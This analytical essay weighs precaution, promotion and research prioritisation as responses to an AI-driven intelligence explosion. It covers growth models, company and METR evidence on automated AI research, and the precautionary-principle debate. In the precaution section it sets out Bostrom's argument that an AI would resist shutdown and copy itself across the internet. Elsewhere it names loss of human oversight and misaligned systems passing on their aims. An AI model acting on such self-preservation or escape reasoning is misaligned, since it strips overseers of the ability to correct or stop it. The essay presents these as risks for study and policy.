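# How society and science should respond to a possible intelligence explosion: precaution, promotion or research prioritisation

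## What an intelligence explosion is and how likely it looks

An intelligence explosion is an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. AI systems would take over the research that produces AI systems, and each generation would help to build the next one faster. Nobody has yet seen this happen, but frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, now use those models for a good part of their own research. This has turned an old speculation into a practical question for governments. The proposed responses fall into three camps: precaution, which would hold AI development back until developers can show that it is safe; promotion, which would welcome development and clear its path; and research prioritisation, which would above all fund safety research so that it stays ahead of what the systems can do. How good each response looks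 depends partly on how likely an explosion is and how fast it would be.

### From Good's argument to a working definition

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026) quotes the statistician I. J. Good's 1965 argument for an intelligence explosion. Good argued that a machine that far surpassed any human in every intellectual activity would also surpass us at designing machines. It could therefore design better machines than people can, those machines could design better ones still, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

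Good's argument gives a reason to think that each machine could improve on the one before, but it does not show that the improvements would stay the same size or come quickly. If each gain were half the previous one, the machines could keep improving forever without the total gain exceeding twice the first. Marcus Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, also distinguished an explosion of speed from an explosion of intelligence (a mind that runs a thousand times faster is not obviously a better mind).

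The definition now in use concerns only the pace of AI progress and no longer requires Good's all-surpassing machine. It comes from *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, September 2026), which defines an intelligence explosion as any dramatic speed-up in which AI compresses years of its own progress into months or less. Its authors include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, two companies with a large stake in the matter. They admit that nobody has yet made the definition precise enough to measure. They focus on explosions driven by software alone, because a company can deploy a better model almost at once, while a better chip takes years of manufacturing and construction.

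Recursive self-improvement is a broader idea than an intelligence explosion. It occurs when people use AI systems to build better AI systems, which then help to build even better ones. A company whose engineers let a model write half their code already has a weak form of it, which may never turn into an explosion.

### How the loop works

Suppose an AI company has a few thousand researchers, and its models become good enough to do some of the research, such as writing code, running experiments and making training data. The company can run many copies at once, so its effective workforce is now the people plus the copies. That larger workforce finds better training methods and ways to run models with less computing power. The next model is then more capable, or the same chips can run more copies of it. Either way, the effective workforce grows again and starts on the model after that.

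If AI systems could do research at an expert level, existing chips might support millions of them. Chan and colleagues start from an estimate that OpenAI alone can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day (tokens are the word fragments in which language models write). On a set of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which is one researcher's working day. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers. Chan and colleagues allow for a tenfold error in either direction, which gives a range of 2 million to 200 million. The estimate assumes that an expert-level system would need about as much computing power to run as today's systems, which are not at that level.

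This kind of feedback has existed for a long time, as when better chips help engineers design better chips. But people have always done an essential part of the work in each cycle, and the number of people grows slowly. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, estimate that the world's research effort grows by less than 5% a year. Full automation would remove this limit. Chan and colleagues estimate that, at the current pace of efficiency gains, the automated workforce would grow a hundredfold within months or years, whereas the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

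### The growth equation

A bigger workforce does not guarantee faster progress, because the problems get harder too. Economists who study innovation have a standard equation for this contest, and Chan and colleagues apply it to AI:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is software quality, dA/dt is the rate at which it improves, and E is the effective amount of research labour. The exponent λ measures how much extra labour helps, and the exponent β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as the software gets better.

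Now suppose that AI systems do all of the research. If software that is twice as efficient lets the company run twice as many automated researchers, then E is proportional to A, and we can put A in its place:

dA/dt = c × A^(1+λ−β)

where c is a constant. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, c × A^(λ−β). Everything now hangs on the sign of λ − β. If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as the software improves. Chan and colleagues write this condition as r > 1, where r = λ/β is the "returns to research effort". At r = 1 progress continues at a steady rate, and below 1 it fades. (Ord uses the letter r for the whole exponent 1+λ−β. His r exceeds 1 in exactly the same cases, but the two numbers are not interchangeable.)

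For their worked example the authors turn to Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who in 2025 estimated the exponents from the history of three subfields of AI research. The averages are λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so λ − β = 0.39. Each doubling of software quality then multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, and the next doubling takes only 76% as long. A tenfold speed-up needs about 8.5 doublings, which the authors round up to nine. They set the first doubling at 4.5 months, roughly today's pace for software gains in training efficiency. The rest follows by multiplication:

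| Doubling | Months it takes | Months since the start | Pace by its end (start = 1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1st | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.3 |
| 3rd | 2.6 | 10.5 | 2.3 |
| 5th | 1.5 | 14.0 | 3.9 |
| 7th | 0.9 | 16.0 | 6.6 |
| 9th | 0.5 | 17.2 | 11.4 |

So about 17 months after full automation, progress is more than ten times as fast as it was at the start. At ten times the starting speed, a year's worth of progress takes about five weeks. Most of the acceleration comes at the end, since after ten months the pace has little more than doubled.

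If the same series continued indefinitely, infinitely many doublings would fit into about 19 months and the software would become infinitely good, which nobody in the field expects. Chan and colleagues point out that researchers must solve some problems in sequence, that hardware speed is limited, and that r must fall below 1 as progress nears physical limits.

Ord finds a further reason for doubt in the equation itself. It treats improvement as a continuous flow in which each gain feeds back instantly, whereas a real loop proceeds in steps, each of which takes some time, which he calls the generation time. In a 1985 toy model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, AI researchers running on ever faster chips double computing speed in two years, then in one, then in six months, and so on, until the speed becomes infinite after four years. This happens only because the steps shrink towards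 zero. If each step had a minimum length, even an hour, only finitely many would fit into four years. Ord thinks such a minimum is very likely. He expects growth to speed up while machines replace people in the loop, then to hold at a fast but steady exponential rate, then to flatten. He doesn't find this reassuring, because a tenfold speed-up would still bring a decade of progress every year, even without an explosion in the mathematical sense.

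How solid are the 1.40 and the 1.01? Not very. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of r for the three subfields lie between 1.2 and 1.9, but the 90% intervals run from 0.73 to 2.09, from 0.38 to 2.71 and from 1.07 to 3.21. Two of the three include values below 1, where there is no explosion at all. The λ of 1.40 is odd as well. Ord, who sets out the same model, takes λ to be 1 at most, because people who work at the same time get in each other's way; a value of 1.40 means that twice the researchers produce more than twice the progress. With λ at 1 and β left at 1.01, r would be 0.99 and progress would slowly fade. (A fresh fit with λ held at 1 might lower β too, so this does not refute the estimate, but it does show how little the example has to spare.)

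Chan and colleagues list other weaknesses. Computing power grew rapidly in the years that the data cover, so some of the progress that the estimate credits to research may have come from the added computing power, which would make r too high. Most estimates also leave out improvements that developers make after a model's main training, which would make r too low. Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by counting the people who published papers, which could make r too high or too low.

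### Four frictions

The equation already accounts for diminishing returns through β. Chips, farming and drug development have all needed more and more researchers to keep up the same rate of progress. The equation omits three other frictions.

One obstacle is computing power, because researchers have to test their ideas on the same scarce chips that everything else uses. Chan and colleagues concede that, on the limited data available, a software-driven explosion is impossible if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. More efficient algorithms don't help by themselves, since they reduce the computing power needed for experiments and training runs in the same proportion. The obstacle shrinks if small experiments predict large results well enough. Researchers can already extrapolate this way to some extent, but nobody knows how far they can extrapolate. Data could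 also run short, particularly in fields such as biology, where a model cannot check its own attempts as quickly as it can in mathematics or coding.

Tasks that resist automation could also limit the speed-up. If people still do a tenth of the work at their old speed, the whole can go at most ten times faster, even if machines do the rest instantly. Tom Davidson and colleagues have shown in a model that automation could in principle overcome this limit if it advances fast enough in both software and hardware. But there are no data on which tasks will resist automation or how much they will matter.

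The last friction is that training a frontier model can take three months or more. In the worked example, the third doubling of software quality takes 2.6 months and the ninth about two weeks, so from the third doubling onwards, quality doubles faster than a company can now train a new model from scratch. The example therefore needs much shorter training runs, or large gains from reworking existing models. Both happen today on a modest scale. This friction seems the hardest of the four to dismiss, because more researchers, however clever, do not obviously shorten a run that is already under way.

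### The evidence so far

Most figures on how much AI research is automated come from AI companies themselves. Anthropic reports that AI systems wrote over 80% of its approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. It also reports that AI completed 26% of its research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March. OpenAI and Google say AI assists with nearly all of their technical work.

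Anthropic admits that the amount of code written is a poor measure of research. The Decoder reports that the company's developers produced eight times as much code in the second quarter of 2026 as they did before coding agents, and that Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the real gain. In a survey of 130 employees, the median estimate was a fourfold gain in output, and Anthropic thinks the true gain is somewhat lower. Thomas Kwa (2026) of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, infers from the code figure that researchers became more than twice as productive, provided that the quality of the code did not fall. Some of his colleagues disagree.

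We have good reason to distrust what people say about their own speed. In an experiment in early 2025, METR (2026) found that experienced programmers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they used AI. A later round suggested an 18% speed-up for some of the same programmers, but the margin of error included no effect. The later sample was also biased, because the programmers and tasks that stood to gain most from AI tended to drop out.

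METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, draws on about eleven weeks of access to Anthropic's internal data, including scores for unreleased models. The blogger TheZvi quotes its main conclusions at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR judges that Anthropic now improves its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's own benchmark index, the ratio is 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the current acceleration, and guesses that AI accounts for most of it, perhaps 80%.

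This is the strongest evidence that the feedback loop has begun, but outsiders can hardly check it. Anthropic redacted most of the material that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) sets out METR's doubts about its own number: the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress in the comparison years may have been unusually slow. METR treats informal staff polls, in which employees claimed to work up to 12 times as fast, as very weak evidence. People also remain in charge of the work. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who noted that METR found AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

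In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) thinks a doubling of the pace of progress is much more significant than it sounds. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study and did not see the unredacted text. She works backwards from the doubling to the increase in research labour needed to produce it. Capabilities grow from both computing power and better methods, so if only the methods speed up, they must improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better methods takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, labour must rise by the square of that speedup, or four to nine times. Allowing for ideas getting harder to find brings her estimate to about ten times. She acknowledges that the calculation rests on simple assumptions. If she is right, it also means that a tenfold gain in labour has only doubled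 the pace of progress.

Tom Cunningham and colleagues, in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (July 2026), set a test for whether the loop can sustain itself: AI systems must be able to accelerate progress with no growth in outside inputs such as human staff and training compute. A software-driven explosion has to pass this test. Chan and colleagues, who rely on this work, judge that the productivity gains had not reached the threshold but that newer systems were probably getting close. Anthropic's doubling does not show whether the loop can sustain itself, because the company's computing power and staff were also growing.

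The sceptics made their case before METR published, or largely from other data. The economics writer Noah Smith summarises it on his blog, Noahpinion. Ramez Naam, a technologist and author, argued in September that OpenAI's figures show AI automating only short stretches of research, that diminishing returns will offset the gains and demand exponentially more money and computing power, and that progress had shown no sign of acceleration. The last point now looks weak. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) had already found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures in April, though it attributed this to reasoning models, a new kind of model and not in itself a sign of the loop. METR's figures are harder to reconcile with Naam's claim. His other points stand, and METR's account of AI as mainly an assistant gives some support to the first.

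Luis Garicano and Alex Imas accept that progress has sped up, but say each unit of it has taken more resources than the last. They estimate that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an explosion less likely. Chan and colleagues would agree that ideas are getting harder to find, since that is what a β of 1.01 means. The two groups disagree about whether the extra labour outweighs the extra difficulty once machines do all the work.

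No company has reached that point, so nobody has measured r there. A few more months of rising growth rates would not settle the question, because measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor exclude an explosion. Ord gives the example of a capability measure that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If that pattern continued, it would never lead to an explosion in the mathematical sense, although it looks like the start of one. AI has probably begun to speed up AI research at one leading company at least, but by far less than it would take to fit years of progress into months. Nobody has found an obstacle that would stop the speed-up at its current level. METR saw no significant bottleneck for the next twelve months, although it changed its mind about this several times during the study and is not confident. Chan and colleagues cite a tentative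 extrapolation in which AI could carry out months-long research projects by mid-2028.

### What an explosion would bring

Chan and colleagues, who call for more government oversight and preparation, see three dangers. First, AI capabilities could advance faster than society can steer them and adapt, especially where defence depends on slow physical work. AI might speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to make and administer each dose of vaccine. Second, people could lose oversight and control. If they stop taking part in the research, they lose the chance and the skill to notice faults, so a system with the wrong aims could pass them on to its successors. Third, checks on power within and between states and companies could fail, because they work only while nobody can vastly out-think everyone else. An explosion could also bring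 forward by years or decades the benefits AI would otherwise deliver later, including medical cures and perhaps atom-by-atom manufacturing, and the same systems could accelerate research into their own safety.

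## Three answers and what separates them

Precaution means restricting a possibly catastrophic activity before anyone has proved the danger. Promotion means welcoming advanced AI and removing obstacles to its development. Research prioritisation means directing money, computing power and people to safety research so that it stays ahead of capability. Safety research is work on making AI systems do what people intend, testing them and limiting the harm they can do, while capability research makes systems able to do more, or do it more cheaply.

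A government or company can try to change at least four things about AI, and the three answers differ on each of them. Placing the answers on a single line from "stop" to "go", with research somewhere in the middle, would leave out some of these differences.

| | How capable systems may become | How fast they improve | What arrives first | What people use AI for |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Precaution | A limit that rises only when developers show that the next step is safe | Slower | Safety methods, because capability has to wait for them | No dangerous uses, even before any harm occurs |
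| Promotion | No limit | Faster | Whatever developers and customers want most | As many things as possible |
| Research prioritisation | No limit | No direct change | Safety methods, because they get more resources | Safety research before other work |

Slowing all AI research equally does not change the order in which its results arrive. Suppose that developers are four years away from a dangerous system, and that safety researchers need six years to learn how to control it. If a government halves the speed of all AI research, the four years become eight and the six become twelve, so the dangerous system still comes first. If it halves the speed of capability research alone, the control methods arrive two years before the system. Doubling the speed of safety research alone also works, because the methods then arrive in three years, one year before the system. A general slowdown does help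 with work whose pace doesn't depend on AI research. A parliament that needs five years to pass a law would be a year late without the slowdown and three years early with it.

Ord points out that AI-driven research may speed up capabilities more than safety research or deliberation inside the company. An intelligence explosion could therefore change the order in which developments happen, as well as their speed.

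Rules about how AI is used can work without changing the speed of AI development or the order in which research is done. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) argues that major discoveries require experiments, which take time however intelligent the experimenter is. It recommends that governments restrict which actions AI systems may take, how much damage those actions can do and which secrets the systems can learn, instead of limiting their intelligence. A supporter of any of the three answers could accept some rules of this kind.

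### Who has to prove what

Under precaution, a developer has to justify the work before it goes ahead. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in his own name, proposes one version of this in an essay on restraining AI capabilities. He thinks a company whose system might kill everyone should have to produce a safety case (a structured argument that the system is safe) at least as detailed as those for nuclear power or commercial flight. He also thinks it should be illegal to proceed until a neutral third party certifies that the system meets clear standards. He notes that this is vastly more than AI companies have to do now. But he criticises people who would wait for a formal proof or an overwhelming consensus, because waiting is also dangerous.

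Precaution would be the wrong answer if waiting did not make the outcome safer. This could happen because there was never much danger, because less careful developers carried on, or because nobody learned anything useful in the meantime. So a person can think AI is extremely dangerous and still reject precaution.

Supporters of promotion put the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict development, so development continues unless there is good evidence of harm. This approach works well when people can notice a fault and repair it. It would be the wrong answer if a single mistake with an advanced system could do catastrophic and permanent damage, because the evidence would come too late to prevent it.

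Research prioritisation lets developers carry on without proving anything. Instead, the people who direct resources have to show that those resources improve safety at least as fast as capability grows. This approach would be wrong if extra resources could not keep safety research ahead, for example because the research needs long experiments that money cannot shorten. It could even backfire if the results mostly helped developers build more capable systems.

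### Joy's relinquishment and Kurzweil's reply

Bill Joy (2000), then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, argued for precaution long before today's AI models existed. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, he called for "relinquishment", which meant limiting the development of technologies that are too dangerous by "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". He was worried about genetic engineering, nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of atoms) and robotics because their products might copy themselves. Unlike a bomb, which explodes only once, a self-copying machine can become many, and Joy feared that small groups could make one without rare materials or large facilities.

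Joy considered building defences instead but rejected the idea. The engineer Eric Drexler had proposed a nanotechnological shield to protect living things against runaway machines, but Joy thought the shield could malfunction and attack living things itself. His model was the United States' decision to give up biological weapons without waiting for other countries, which treaties on biological and chemical weapons later built on. He admitted that checking compliance would be difficult, and more so the harder it is to tell forbidden work from legitimate work. Nuclear tests release radioactivity that other countries can measure, but robotics and genetic engineering would be mostly commercial, so inspectors would have to find the dangerous part of an ordinary business.

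The inventor Ray Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, agreed that the dangers were real, and had helped alert Joy to them. He wrote that they disagreed about the "granularity" of relinquishment. He thought giving up a whole field such as nanotechnology was impossible, because the field grows out of a general trend towards smaller devices, to which countless separate projects contribute. He argued that a ban would drive the work underground and leave it to the least responsible people. It would also lead to avoidable deaths, since the same research could produce treatments for cancer.

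His alternative was "fine-grained relinquishment", giving up specific dangerous designs while the rest of the field goes ahead. One example was a guideline proposed by the Foresight Institute, which Drexler had founded, that nanotechnologists should not build anything that could copy itself in a natural environment. Another was a ban on self-copying devices that carry their own instructions for copying. Devices would instead have to fetch the instructions from a secure central server, where access could be denied. Kurzweil also wanted regulators, technical defences and computer-assisted police surveillance. So although he said he was often cast as the optimist, he favoured promotion of the field with precaution for a few things within it. *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), another reply to Joy, was more dismissive and called Joy's thoughts about relinquishment unrealistic.

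Joy's best precedent, the giving up of biological weapons, fits Kurzweil's fine-grained version of relinquishment better than Joy's own. Countries gave up the weapons, but none stopped peaceful biological work such as vaccine development. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) includes this point in its survey, as part of a criticism of relinquishment by James Hughes. Hughes added that AI research has no such clear line between safe and dangerous work. If he is right, fine-grained relinquishment also has a problem, because it depends on drawing that line.

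Kurzweil cited computer viruses as evidence that defences can keep up. He estimated that viruses did damage worth much less than 0.1% of the benefits of computers and networks. But computer viruses rarely kill anyone, so defenders could fail at first and still recover. Kurzweil answered that people would respond far more intensely to a deadly threat. They probably would, but this helps only if they survive the first failure and are still able to respond. According to Sotala and Yampolskiy, Kurzweil thought that regulation, partial relinquishment and defensive research might not be enough for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs at or above the human level across a wide variety of fields.

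### Where the answers fit in Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey

Sotala and Yampolskiy sorted the proposals by where they intervene. Some concern society, some put external constraints on an AI system (such as confining it to an isolated computer), and some concern its internal design, above all its goals. They divided the proposals for society into five:

- do nothing;
- integrate AI systems into society through law and trade;
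- regulate research;
- enhance human abilities so that people can keep up;
- relinquish the technology.

Precaution covers relinquishment and much of regulation. Research prioritisation falls under several of the survey's categories. The survey puts safety methods under external constraints and internal design, but puts proposals to fund them under regulation, even though one supporter of such funding, John McGinnis, wanted governments to fund safe AI instead of regulating it.

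Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey of responses to catastrophic risk has no category for promotion. The nearest is "do nothing". They argue that anyone who ignores the risk completely must be confident that AGI is very remote, that it poses no major risk, that little useful work is possible yet, or that it would not matter if AI destroyed humanity. They find none of these reasons convincing. A supporter of promotion who expects an intelligence explosion soon cannot use the first, and very few would want to use the last. But supporters also have an argument that is missing from this list, that the benefits are worth a real risk.

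Promotion can also be defended on grounds of safety. According to Sotala and Yampolskiy, Ben Goertzel and Joel Pitt argue that people should invest in AGI early, while tools and hardware are still primitive, because progress will then be slow and gradual. This argument was reasonable in 2012, but it is much weaker now that companies can run any new method on vast numbers of fast chips.

Sotala and Yampolskiy supported regulation in general but rejected relinquishment, because they knew of no general, multi-use technology that people had given up for good. They also stressed that the proposals are not mutually exclusive. The ones they found promising include regulation, confinement and research into how machines could learn human values.

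### Four measures as test cases

A public grant for safety research restricts nobody, so it is not precaution. But precaution depends on such research, because a developer who must show that a system is safe needs a method for showing it. Supporters of promotion can accept the grant too, particularly if, like McGinnis, they see it as an alternative to regulation. The grant seems to fit research prioritisation best, but it may fall short of that as well, because prioritisation means keeping safety research ahead of capability research. If a government doubles spending on safety research while companies triple their spending on capability research, safety research still falls further behind, though the grant may be worth having anyway.

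A cap on computing power for automated AI research is a form of precaution because it restricts developers before anyone has proved that an intelligence explosion is under way. It is also a form of pacing, which slows capability gains without stopping them, since a company under the cap could still reach any level of capability eventually. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider related tools, including limits on how much capabilities can increase within a set time and ways to pause particular research jobs in data centres.

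Whether the cap also serves research prioritisation depends on how officials write it. A cap on all AI research would slow safety research too, as in the example of the four and six years. A cap that exempts safety research would change the order of results as well as their speed. Enforcing the exemption would raise Joy's problem of verification again, because the same AI systems on the same chips can do both kinds of work, and companies would have a reason to describe capability research as safety research. Supporters of promotion would oppose either version, and they could cite Chan and colleagues' good objection that a government could abuse badly written rules to slow every company except its favourite.

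Export controls, which stop companies from selling advanced chips to certain countries, are harder to classify. The chip supply is a promising place to intervene. Gwern Branwen, whom Sotala and Yampolskiy cite, argued that progress in chips depends on a few expensive factories, which governments can regulate and nobody could build in secret. But controls directly slow only the country that cannot buy the chips. If the country that imposes them uses its advantage to build more capable AI as fast as it can, they are part of a policy of promotion at home. If it is far enough ahead, it could instead slow down and spend the extra time on safety, which Carlsmith calls "burning a lead", and the controls would then serve precaution and research prioritisation. Supporters of promotion may disagree about export controls, since some want their own country to win and others want open markets.

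A subsidy for using AI to design vaccines looks like promotion, because it pays people to use AI and brings a benefit sooner. It can also be differential technological development, which means changing the order in which technologies arrive so that protective ones come before dangerous ones. It counts as research prioritisation only to the extent that the vaccines would limit harm from AI, for example from viruses designed with its help.

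A model with enough knowledge of biology to design vaccines may also help to design viruses, and Chan and colleagues warn that models with such skills could arrive before adequate safeguards against misuse. A supporter of precaution could reasonably ask for the safeguards first. The subsidy also does nothing to speed up production and delivery, which are the slow part. Chan and colleagues list several tools for beneficial uses of AI, including an advance market commitment, which is a promise to buy a product once somebody has made it. If the promise covered finished doses, it would reward manufacturing as well as design.

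### Holding two answers at once

Carlsmith supports both precaution and research prioritisation. In an earlier essay, *Paths and waystations in AI safety*, he names three things a civilisation needs: "safety progress" (the ability to develop new levels of AI capability safely), "risk evaluation" (the ability to track and forecast the danger) and "capability restraint" (the ability to steer or hold back development when safety requires it). The purpose of restraint is to give safety researchers time to work, so he disagrees with campaigners who want the field to give up on technical safety research and work almost exclusively for restraint. He also doubts that a single long pause is the best model. He would prefer lasting rules that apply again at each new level of capability and that developers can realistically meet.

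Anyone choosing between the three answers needs risk evaluation, which does not belong to any one of them. Each answer is wrong under certain conditions, and finding out whether those conditions hold means measuring things such as how quickly safety research reduces the danger.

Precaution and promotion can also be combined if they apply to different systems. Carlsmith discusses a 2025 proposal by Anthony Aguirre to forgo AI that combines generality, autonomy and high capability, and to develop AI tools that lack that combination. Aguirre hopes such tools could provide many of the same benefits, but Carlsmith suspects that people would have to give up more than Aguirre expects. Precaution and promotion exclude each other only when they apply to the same system at the same time, because a developer can't be both allowed to train it now and required to wait.

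## The argument for precaution

The argument for restraining AI before anyone has proved the danger uses the precautionary principle, which comes from environmental law. The principle has a weak form and a strong form, and people who disagree about it often have different forms in mind.

The weak form of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). If an activity threatens serious or irreversible damage, governments may not use a "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against it. They can still decline to act because the available measures cost too much or would not work.

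The strong form of the precautionary principle requires whoever proposes a risky activity to prove first that it is safe. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, find this idea in the World Charter for Nature, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 1982. Under the charter, an activity should not go ahead until its possible harms are fully understood. Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, wants a similar rule for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. In a debate described in Shapira's *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, he defended a ban until scientists agree that developers can build superintelligence safely and controllably, and the public strongly supports it.

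The weak form of the precautionary principle cannot justify restraint by itself, because it removes an excuse for inaction without giving a reason to act. The strong form is unnecessary, because the argument requires only that serious uncertainty about a catastrophe count as a reason to act.

### Four premises

The precautionary argument about an intelligence explosion has four premises. The explosion could do irreversible harm, the probability of that harm is not negligible, nobody could correct the mistake afterwards, and the harm would be worse than the losses from restraint. If all four are true, governments should restrain research that could set off an explosion, even without proof that it would be dangerous.

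Druzin and colleagues defend the claim about irreversible harm with an argument from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. An AI system with almost any goal has a reason to stop people from switching it off, since it cannot achieve the goal once it is off. A very capable system might copy itself across the internet, so that no single switch could turn it off. People might also have come to rely on it to run power grids and financial networks, and shutting it down would then do enormous damage. Druzin and colleagues concede that perhaps none of this will happen. Their argument shows how a loss of control could become permanent, which is all the premise requires, but it doesn't cover every harm that an intelligence explosion might bring, since people could recover from mass unemployment or a wave of cyberattacks.

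Druzin and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which over a third of AI researchers believed that AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. This is weak evidence of how probable such a catastrophe is, because a researcher can believe that something could happen and still think it very unlikely. The growth data give better support for precaution, since Ho and Whitfill's estimates of the returns to research effort are consistent with either an intelligence explosion or progress that fizzles out.

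An intelligence explosion would not necessarily cause a catastrophe. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of an explosion is 20% and the chance that it leads to an irreversible catastrophe is 10%. The combined probability is then 2%. Someone who accepts the 20% but thinks the combined probability is below one in a million must put the chance that an explosion leads to such a catastrophe below 1 in 200,000, and nobody has evidence good enough to justify that much confidence.

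The claim about correction is that rule-makers may not have time to fix their mistakes. They usually learn from failures. After a plane crash, for example, investigators find the fault and engineers fix it in other planes. This takes time, and so does legislation. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and it entered into force 40 months later, in August 2024. In Chan and colleagues' worked example, AI research becomes more than ten times as fast within about 17 months of full automation. If legislators proposed a law on the day of full automation and it took as long as the AI Act, it would enter into force almost two years after research had reached that speed. Small island states made a similar argument during climate negotiations in 1991, when the evidence that people were warming the planet was weaker than it is today. "The proof, we fear, will kill us," said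 their spokesman, Robert van Lierop of Vanuatu. Governments could avoid some of the delay by writing rules in advance and bringing them into force at a warning sign, provided that the sign came early enough.

The premise about cost is the most doubtful of the four, and most of the disagreement about precaution stems from it. The drawbacks of restraint, such as later medical cures, should be compared with the harm that restraint would prevent, rather than with human extinction itself, which is worse than almost any drawback. A measure that lowers the probability of catastrophe from 2% to 1% is worth at most 1% of the harm, and it may prevent nothing if other developers carry on regardless.

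### When to choose by the worst case

In 2006, the philosopher Stephen Gardiner tried to work out when an argument of this kind succeeds. He started from the maximin rule, under which people choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. This is bad advice as a general rule. Someone who followed it could never cross the road to buy aspirin for a headache, because the worst outcome of crossing is death and the worst outcome of staying at home is a headache.

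John Rawls, who used maximin to defend his principles of justice, knew that it is usually irrational and relied on it only in a special situation. According to Steigleder, Graf Keyserlingk and Richter (2024), in *The Argument from Catastrophe in Climate Change*, Gardiner was the first to propose using Rawls's reasoning to justify a precautionary principle. On Gardiner's account, people should choose by the worst case when:

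- they have no reliable probabilities for the outcomes;
- they care little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees;
- the other options could lead to outcomes that they could hardly accept;
- the outcomes they are considering are realistic.

An intelligence explosion seems to meet the requirement about probabilities, or comes close. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* explains that standard decision theory works well when people know the possible outcomes and their probabilities. *‘We simply do not know’* describes a case between full knowledge and ignorance, in which the probability of a catastrophe is known only to be between 1% and 10%. Experts offer estimates for AI, but these are mostly personal judgments, and the growth data are too uncertain to replace them.

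Better probability estimates would not necessarily remove the case for considering the worst outcome. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes two grounds for this focus. One is ambiguity-aversion, which means deciding as if the probabilities were unfavourable because nobody can state them precisely. The other is risk-avoidance, which means giving bad outcomes extra weight, even when the probabilities are precise.

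The outcomes are also realistic enough to take seriously, because companies already use AI to speed up AI research and researchers can describe how the process might accelerate out of control.

The condition that people care little about the gains is much harder to meet. A healthy person in a rich country might be content to wait for advanced AI, but someone with a fatal disease that an AI-designed drug might cure within five years would not. The condition is easier to meet if restraint only delays the benefits and most of the people who will ever enjoy them have not been born yet.

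The requirement about unacceptable outcomes is also a problem. Permanently losing control of AI is clearly unacceptable, but comparing worst cases favours caution only if the worst result of caution is tolerable. Steigleder and colleagues criticise climate ethicists for overlooking this. They want strong action on climate change, but argue that the measures against it may carry catastrophic risks. Precautions against AI could carry such risks too. A worldwide ban might need military threats to enforce it, and a halt in one country might let less careful developers elsewhere take the lead.

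Steigleder and colleagues also point out that Rawls's situation was a thought experiment, with one representative chooser and two well-defined options. In real life nobody chooses for humanity. A government with a strict climate policy may lose the next election to a party that scraps it, and polluting industries may move abroad. *Radical Optionality* similarly warns that strict AI regulation could drive development to places with less oversight. It adds that precaution offers little guidance on what to regulate, because precaution starts from uncertainty about the risks it is meant to address.

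These difficulties count more heavily against some measures than others. In March 2024 the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a group of leading scientists, proposed that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without human approval and help. Such a rule would leave existing models in use, so hospitals and laboratories would keep most of the benefits, and the most likely drawback would be slower progress. The rule meets Gardiner's conditions fairly well if rival developers also accept it. An indefinite halt to all AI research meets them much less well, because it would give up far more and be harder to enforce.

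*There is no core to precaution* rejects the search for a single rule. It argues that several precautionary practices from navigation match our intuitions better than Gardiner's principle, and that nobody can rank these practices from weak to strong. This seems right about how careful people behave, since a captain who slows down in fog is taking a precaution without comparing worst cases. On this view, a failure to meet Gardiner's conditions would not rule out every kind of caution about AI.

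### Paralysis, tiny probabilities and the danger of waiting

Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong form of the precautionary principle is paralysing, because it forbids "regulation, inaction, and every step in between". Applied to AI, it would forbid a developer from building a superintelligent system, because the developer cannot prove that the system will not kill people. It would also forbid a government from banning the system, because the system might have cured cancer, and so the government cannot prove that the ban will not kill people.

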